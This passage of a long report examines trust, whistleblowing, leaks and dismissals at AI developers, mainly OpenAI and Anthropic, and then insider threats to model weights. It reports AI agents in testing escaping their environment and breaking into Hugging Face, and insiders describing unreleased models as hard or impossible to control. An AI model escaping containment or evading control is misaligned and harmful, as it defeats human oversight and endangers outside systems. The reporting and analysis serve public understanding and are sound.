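The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money. They would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism that let staff raise concerns in public,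 as long as they protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most controversial, since it would protect some leaks. But the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed. Judging by the survey of US federal workers, most employees already do something close to this. The principle still leaves open who decides that a channel has failed, and an impatient employee could reach that conclusion long before her employer did.

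OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. In July, people who described themselves as OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from approaching regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

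Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a cycle also seen at Meta and Google, in which a company sets up a team to reduce the harm its products do, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some of the idealists speak out. In Platformer's view, OpenAI's mission had arguably made this more likely by attracting people who were likely to take a broken promise about safety personally. However, the signatories wrote about the whole industry and disclosed few specific dangers, so their letter is better evidence of distrust than of misconduct.

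### Departures in 2025 and early 2026

Fewer of the next departures were about catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired away several researchers with very large pay offers, which can attract people who have no complaint about their employer. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the same year and suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company. A senior executive told staff that a company that releases AI should help solve the problems it causes as well as write about them.

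Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. In a memo quoted by Dataconomy, he wrote that he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". The company had rejected his requests for staff and computing power. Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, went to Anthropic. But in the same month that Tworek left, three researchers who had helped to start Thinking Machines, a competitor founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. Engineers who return to a former employer probably don't think it is irredeemable, although pay may also influence their decision.

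In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and she explained why in a New York Times essay. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that the company would come to use this to manipulate them, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations. Hitzig's disagreement was over what the company's incentives would make it do later, which no document could have settled, so she dissented openly without needing to leak anything.

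The same week, newspapers reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, a claim she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell from these two statements whether her opposition played any part in the dismissal.

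By the middle of 2026 OpenAI was also merging safety with research under one executive, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. Putting safety staff closer to researchers could give them more influence, but employees who remembered what had happened to the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had reason to doubt that it would.

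### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from the New York Times, as relayed in a letter from members of Congress that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If it is accurate, it is the clearest case at OpenAI of an internal warning that went unheeded, proved right and then reached the press.

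OpenAI briefly let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the break-in. On 1 September the news site The Information reported on Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The team reportedly found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

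OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each researcher had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

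The three researchers replied on 8 October with posts on X and an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). The table sets out their version.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring; METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way |
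| Mikita Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour; seeking commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Directors and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it, but IT did not; she reported the accidental click within minutes |

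All three denied being The Information's source and argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, since someone worried about a design might leak it in the hope that publicity would stop it. According to accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI accused them of a pattern of misconduct without giving specific examples, so the dismissals do not show that the company had found the source it was looking for.

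Press reports also differ about what the three allegedly shared. The Free Press Journal referred to the design of OpenAI's models, whereas Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because people use them both to hide misconduct and to keep private conversations private. The lost messages might have cleared the researchers as easily as incriminated them.

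The dates, the company's stated reasons and the existence of the letter are well documented. The accounts of the phone checks and the Signal chats come from press reports. The two sides still dispute whether anyone shared confidential information, whether clear rules forbade it and whether the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, but it could have shared the details privately with the three. Balesni invited it to do so in writing and predicted that it would not, because he considered the stated reason a pretext.

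In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), three critics, including the researcher who had left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The timing does look bad, since Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks earlier. But a company can promise evaluators access and still decide what they receive. The objection would be stronger if it turned out that OpenAI had agreed to share the information in question.

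Members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers". That description does not fit the researchers' own account well, because they say they were doing authorised work with outside experts. If OpenAI is right, they may have leaked or reported externally, depending on whether the information concerned a danger. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 depended on almost the same question, whether sending material to outside researchers was normal practice or a breach. OpenAI had apparently still not made the answer clear to its employees.

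Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and were "left guessing where the line is". Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". This is second-hand evidence from people with reason to resent the company, though they were well placed to hear from friends who still worked there. In its public reply, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included clear rules for working with outside organisations. Korbak and colleagues still described themselves as immensely proud of their work, and they ended the letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023.

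On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked him to say by 13 November what the three had disclosed and to whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also noted that OpenAI's earlier reply to Casar, on 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

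### Which came first, distrust or disclosure?

Several people clearly distrusted OpenAI before they spoke out. Kokotajlo had doubts before the board crisis, and the exit agreement then gave him a specific grievance to make public. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he criticised them publicly. They gave these accounts after leaving, though, and people who have just quit are likely to remember more of the bad days. OpenAI has no public equivalent of Google's staff survey, so outsiders can't check how typical these accounts are.

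The exit agreements are the best evidence that disclosure also causes distrust. The Right to Warn letter came 18 days after they were exposed, and the first of its four principles deals with such agreements. Some of the signatories had lost faith in OpenAI much earlier, so the exposure gave them an example to cite as much as a new reason to distrust the company. The October dismissals may have had a similar effect. OpenAI was trying to find a leak and, according to the researchers, frightened people who had nothing to do with the leak.

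The increase in criticism after May 2024 does not necessarily reflect more distrust. OpenAI had just released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, so people who had been unhappy for years could then say so. There was also more to disclose. An employee who trusted the company as much in 2026 as in 2023 might still have felt obliged to report that its agents were breaking into other companies' servers.

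Growth alone would have greatly increased the number of disclosures. OpenAI had about 770 employees during the board crisis and several thousand by 2026. If one employee in 500 disclosed something each year, regardless of trust, a staff of 770 would produce one or two disclosures a year and a staff of 5,000 would produce ten. More reporters were also looking for sources, and a possible stock market listing at $1 trillion made any secret more newsworthy than it would have been at $86 billion. The company also had more to fear. According to the Free Press Journal, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI was arrested shortly before the October dismissals for allegedly bugging a meeting room used by executives, which may help explain why the company's security team was so suspicious.

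Average trust also rises if the most distrustful safety researchers leave, even when nobody who remains has changed their mind. OpenAI then hired replacements who knew about the quarrels of 2024 and must have thought the company worth joining even after half of its safety staff had left. They included Wang, who returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, and Balesni, who had helped to found the safety organisation Apollo Research.

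## Do AI companies with better safety reputations have fewer leaks and defections?

If employees protect companies they believe in, the developers best known for caution should lose fewer people to rivals and have fewer leaks to the press. Anthropic is the natural test case because its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and have since presented it as the more safety-minded company. Anthropic looks better than OpenAI, Meta and xAI on the few things outsiders can count, but the counts are tiny, and pay, growth and press attention could explain much of the difference.

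A reputation for safety is only a rough proxy for perceived legitimacy, because it reflects outsiders' opinions and employees may disagree. In July 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the leading developers' safety practices and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each.

### Who stays and who moves

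SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found in its 2025 report on tech talent that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

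Anyone who had completed two years by then must have joined by 2023, when Anthropic was a small startup and many recruits already shared its founders' worries. They also held shares that were rising fast in value, which gave them a good reason to stay whatever they thought of the management. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had also held some of its British staff to non-compete agreements of up to a year, so its figure may partly reflect how hard it is to leave.

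The ratios need a correction for company size, because a bigger company has more people who could leave. If OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, two would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI, far below the eight-to-one ratio. But Anthropic was also hiring quickly, and a company with many vacancies will draw people from many employers. The ratios are decent evidence that engineers preferred Anthropic in 2025, but not of why they preferred it.

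Safety had little to do with why people returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who knew some of the startup's employees and thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Established companies could pay more in cash, their shares looked easier to sell, and they had more computing power for research. The researcher also mentioned frustration at Thinking Machines over unclear product plans, although the company had apparently dealt with that by then.

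One of those who returned, Barret Zoph, left amid a dispute. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told her own staff that OpenAI did not share these concerns, and that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier he was thinking of leaving. Another of the startup's co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta, which was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. His move is not evidence that he considered Meta unusually legitimate. A count of moves between companies includes cases like these along with resignations over principle.

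### Leaving over China and the Pentagon

Yao Shunyu, a physicist turned AI researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year. He wrote on his website that Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, accounted for about 40% of his decision. He believed most of his colleagues also disagreed with that description. He did not disclose his other reasons because they involved internal information.

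Yao defected to a rival company, partly out of conviction, and seems to have kept Anthropic's secrets. His case also shows that legitimacy is hard to treat as a single quantity. Anthropic's leaders see keeping advanced AI away from authoritarian governments as part of acting responsibly, but this position, which some employees admire, can make it impossible for a Chinese colleague to stay.

Anthropic's dispute with the American military instead led employees at rival companies to press their own leaders. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its $200 million contract. According to *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a senior official threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, and some of Anthropic's own engineers were uneasy. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of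 Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. Several hundred Google employees later asked Sundar Pichai to turn down classified military work, but Google went ahead with the agreement that prompted Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori to resign from DeepMind.

The first letter is some of the best evidence that a developer can win support by taking a stand on principle, since the signatories publicly sided with a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and most of the signatories presumably kept working for Google or OpenAI and didn't leak their employer's secrets.

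### What anonymous insiders disclosed

AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. Of those 16, seven were about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta, one about Anthropic and none about Google DeepMind. The table shows these counts alongside the other figures.

| Company | Safety grade, July 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Safety-related anonymous disclosures (AIWI) |
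|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 80% | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 67% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 78% | 0 |
| Meta | D | 64% | 2 |
| xAI | D | No figure | 6 |

Anthropic and xAI roughly fit the hypothesis. OpenAI does not, because it had the second-best grade and the most disclosures. DeepMind had a middling grade and no disclosures, although several of its researchers have since resigned in protest. Meta had a poor grade and only two disclosures, despite employing far more people than any of the others.

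Not all of these disclosures came from employees. The sources for the Anthropic case, about its dispute with the Pentagon, included senior government officials. One xAI case came from a former Pentagon contracting official, and another, about the use of xAI's chatbot Grok to monitor government staff, came from federal workers. In an OpenAI case about subpoenas the company had sent to nonprofit critics, the people who spoke out were mostly the recipients. The only OpenAI employee AIWI names in that case, Joshua Achiam, criticised the company openly. Without these four cases, OpenAI has six, xAI four, Meta two and Anthropic none.

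The remaining cases still reflect more than distrust. More than thirty current and former xAI workers described users asking Grok for sexual images of children, and Grok sometimes producing them. This was serious enough that a more loyal workforce might have reported it too. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests from months to days. Another source revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to search internal messages and documents for clues about who had leaked information. That disclosure adds one case to OpenAI's count, partly because the company was looking for leakers.

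Journalists also choose which companies to investigate, and AIWI chose which stories to include. A developer that few reporters cover will have few recorded leaks. The selection rightly leaves out accidents. In March 2026, for example, Fortune reported that Anthropic had mistakenly released the source code of its coding tool, which had nothing to do with whether employees trusted the company.

### How far a handful of cases can mislead

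Comparisons of leak rates between companies are uncertain. If one company had 5 leaks among 5,000 employees and another had 1 among 2,500, their rates would be 1.0 and 0.4 leaks per thousand employees. The first would appear two and a half times as leaky, though there were only six leaks in total.

Statisticians usually express the uncertainty in such a rate as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The interval is about 0.3 to 2.3 per thousand for the larger company and about 0.01 to 2.2 per thousand for the smaller one. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the larger company's true leak rate could be much higher than the smaller one's, or it could be lower.

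The same point can be made without intervals. If employees at both companies were equally likely to leak, each leak would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the larger company, which has two-thirds of the staff. The chance that at least five of the six leaks came from there would be:

6 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.35

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time. If both companies had ten times as many leaks (50 and 10), the intervals would only just stop overlapping.

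AIWI's count of seven cases for OpenAI and one for Anthropic is not much better evidence. If OpenAI had twice as many employees and the true rates per employee were equal, OpenAI would have at least seven of the eight cases about 20% of the time. That figure also assumes the cases are independent, but one scandal can easily produce several disclosures. The tally is only a slight reason to think that Anthropic leaked less than OpenAI up to February 2026.

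### Signatures and donations

Petition signatures far outnumber leaks. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total soon passed 1,200, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course*.

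These signatures would be a poor measure of distrust, because employees who signed were agreeing with their company's position at Anthropic and OpenAI but contradicting their chief executive at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection to this way of thinking the same day, although the chief scientist of Meta AI had signed, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

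Of the first twenty signatories shown in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. None works at xAI. Most of the twenty are executives or well-known researchers, so they are not a representative sample of the signatories. Even a full breakdown by company would show only how many employees worry about the speed of AI research, a worry that is close to official policy at Anthropic.

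Political donations may be more revealing, since employees choose them privately and the larger ones become public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a group that had raised more than $125 million by February 2026 and favours innovation over a patchwork of state rules. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' donations aligned with Anthropic's side. These employees disagreed with their leaders about regulation but continued to work for them.

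### Anthropic's promises and its critics

Anthropic has done some of the things that made OpenAI's employees distrust their company. In July 2024, weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had included non-disparagement agreements in some severance deals. He conceded that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that some agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped using them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. OpenAI's terms were harsher, but the scarcity of public criticism from former Anthropic employees before mid-2024 is also somewhat hard to interpret, because some of them had signed these agreements.

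In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its leaders argued that stopping while competitors carried on would not make the world safer. The research on disappointed believers suggests that this was risky for the company, because it had recruited people partly on the strength of that commitment. Outsiders saw no wave of leaks or protest resignations afterwards. But AIWI's cases end that same month, so they would not include a slow reaction.

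Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a public warning earlier in February, partly to write poetry. He left before the company announced the change, so the announcement cannot explain his resignation. Axios noted that week that most people at the AI companies were still confident they could steer the technology safely.

Outside critics were less forgiving. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing the dropped commitment and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The statement shows that Anthropic's reputation had become contested, but not whether its employees agreed with the criticism.

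### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read criticism of Anthropic came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had barely started working there. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

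Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the systems first. His objection is a value challenge in Hirsch and Andrews's terms, and giving the safety team more computing power would not have answered it.

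*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that, by his own account, the whistleblower had worked at Anthropic for four months. Employees' shares begin to vest after six months, so he gave up all of his by leaving. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. The length of his service is disputed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed about two months, and mentions critics who say it was six weeks.

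When Mills asked about Anthropic's conduct, Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what competition would lead it to do later. Axios called him a whistleblower, but his resignation is better described as open dissent because he revealed no document and reported no specific wrongdoing. His claim that executives express more fear in private than to the press was the closest he came to disclosing something confidential.

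His colleagues' public agreement was more unusual than his message. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human interests and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024.

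Within days, Amodei responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September that proposed an industry slowdown. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, followed by a global agreement. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

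Coxon and Amodei agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Coxon rejected that reasoning in a Q&A on X, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. He wrote that if the race was inevitable, you should not take part in it. He thought Anthropic's leaders had largely started the latest stage of the race because they were so sure it would happen anyway.

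An employee who cares about procedural justice might give Amodei some credit for answering a critic respectfully and in detail. A sceptic would point out that he gave up little by agreeing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the important question was who should set the pace, and that Amodei was a poor choice because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It is also unclear whether Coxon changed anything. Amodei had signed the petition on pacing in July, so he may have been planning the essay long before the resignation.

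Coxon is a poor example of a believer who felt betrayed. He joined Anthropic after it had dropped its pause commitment, so he can hardly have taken the job because of that commitment. He is more like the drug-company insiders who noticed fraud soon after changing employers, although what he objected to was already public.

### Does open dissent replace leaking?

Hubinger's reply suggests one way a trusted developer might have fewer leaks. An employee who can say publicly that the company has no adequate plan, and keep his job, has less need to tell a reporter anonymously. In late November Axios still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead. Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs that autumn in a dispute over contacts with outsiders, but theirs is not a fair comparison, because OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, whereas Hubinger had only expressed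 an opinion that his chief executive largely shared. A harder test would be how Anthropic treats an employee who openly attacks something Amodei defends, such as the decision to drop the pause commitment.

The strongest evidence against the idea that companies with better safety reputations have fewer leaks is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees at several companies felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some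 feared executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security.

Some of this information was already public, because Anthropic had announced that an unreleased model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The accounts of how models behaved in internal tests were probably confidential, so at least some of the sources were leaking. These disclosures came two months after Anthropic's chief executive publicly agreed with a departing critic. Open dissent had not ended anonymous disclosure at the two companies taken together.

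Mills does not give the number of sources from each company, and some may have worked at neither. If twenty of them came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, the report would fit the hypothesis quite well. An even split would count against it, because Anthropic would have had more sources relative to its size than OpenAI.

Open dissent also lets employees share opinions, but not confidential facts. Hubinger could give his own estimate of the risk without revealing anything about a particular model, and Coxon could attack the race without showing anyone a document. An employee who wants the public to know how an unreleased model behaved in a test has to keep quiet or break a rule, unless the company publishes the result or lets outside evaluators do so. Greater freedom to criticise may therefore reduce leaks by employees frustrated at not being heard, but not leaks by employees who believe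 the public needs a particular fact.

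## Does employee trust make model weights and secrets safer?

Employees' trust probably helps to prevent both anonymous leaks about how a model behaved in a test and theft of the model's weights, but it matters most for protecting what employees know. Such leaks can embarrass a developer, and stolen weights let somebody else run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer can usually do more to protect the weights by giving fewer people access to them than by earning employees' trust.

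### What an insider could take or damage

The best-known framework for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts. The framework lists 38 ways to steal weights. Some target people directly, such as bribery, extortion and placing a trained candidate in a job, but the experts thought insiders were a significant risk in many of the technical categories too. RAND also describes five levels of security. A company at level 2 can stop most opportunistic professional hackers, but that level doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for such a company. Level 3 is the first that should stop a disgruntled employee, and level 4 should stop most operations by leading state agencies.

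Weights are valuable because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and costs less than half a cent to process about 750 words. But the weight files are very large, and most employees can work with a model without read access to them. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few machines, watch for large transfers and make staff use software that cannot copy the weights.

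Research methods are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Someone can explain an important one in a half-hour call, and a departing engineer may not realise that what she knows is secret. Experts at the study's workshop were most worried about threats that work through people, including employees who reveal too much at conferences.

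An insider can also do harm without taking anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who might use an unreleased model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or corrupt the next model's training data. Some staff have access to versions without the usual safety filters, which makes misuse easier.

Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that the security standard it was applying didn't cover "sophisticated insiders", because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An employee working with a foreign intelligence service would be one example. OpenAI's safety framework sets a goal that safeguards withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, but doesn't show that they do.

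### How trust might help

Employees who feel well treated have less reason to seek revenge, which prosecutors said was Joshua Schulte's motive for copying the CIA's hacking tools. They may also be more willing to report suspicious behaviour. An engineer who notices a colleague downloading unusual files at midnight will find it easier to report if she expects the security team to question him politely rather than escort him out of the building. She could still stay quiet out of loyalty if he is a friend.

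Trust could also help employees under outside pressure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which a recruiter persuades someone to do a small favour, then reveals that it was a serious breach and threatens to expose them unless they do more. An employee who expects her company to forgive an honest mistake can escape by confessing early.

Finally, security measures often slow work down, and people who see no point in a rule look for ways around it. Staff who believe that their company's models are dangerous and that its leaders take the danger seriously may accept the delays. Some will even ask for stricter controls, as Leopold Aschenbrenner says he did at OpenAI.

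### Support, fairness and sabotage

Researchers have studied grievances more than the other routes, but even that evidence is thin. The Carnegie Mellon University study *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) argued that companies rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing employees. It proposed adding "positive incentives", management practices that make people want to act in their employer's interest.

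The researchers began with three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. Using public sources, they rated each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection to co-workers and perceived organisational support (the belief that an employer values its staff and cares about their well-being). Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection to co-workers in one. The low support scores are unsurprising because the researchers had chosen disgruntled people.

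They then surveyed 23 insider-threat professionals, each from a different organisation. Few people will admit to sabotage, so they asked these professionals to estimate how often digital theft and sabotage happened where they worked, and how supported and fairly treated the typical employee felt. Organisations where employees felt more supported had less misbehaviour. So did those where employees felt more fairly treated, though this link was somewhat weaker. Both results were statistically significant at the 95% level.

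With 23 organisations, a correlation must be at least about 0.41 in size to pass a standard two-sided test at that level. A result that only just passed would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.70, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong. The same person supplied both measures for each organisation. A security officer who dislikes her company might underrate its fairness and overestimate its thefts, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a company that has suffered a theft may tighten its rules and leave its staff feeling less supported. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from the survey or show causation.

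Perceived support also resembles job satisfaction more than it resembles legitimacy. The fairness questions, which include some on procedural justice, come closer to legitimacy, but they were more weakly related to misbehaviour than perceived support was.

### When monitoring backfires

Watching employees can make them behave worse, according to Thiel, Bonner and colleagues' *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. But this could mean that employers monitor workplaces where people already steal.

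To test for cause, the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat. The monitored group cheated more and was also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers concluded that surveillance weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions.

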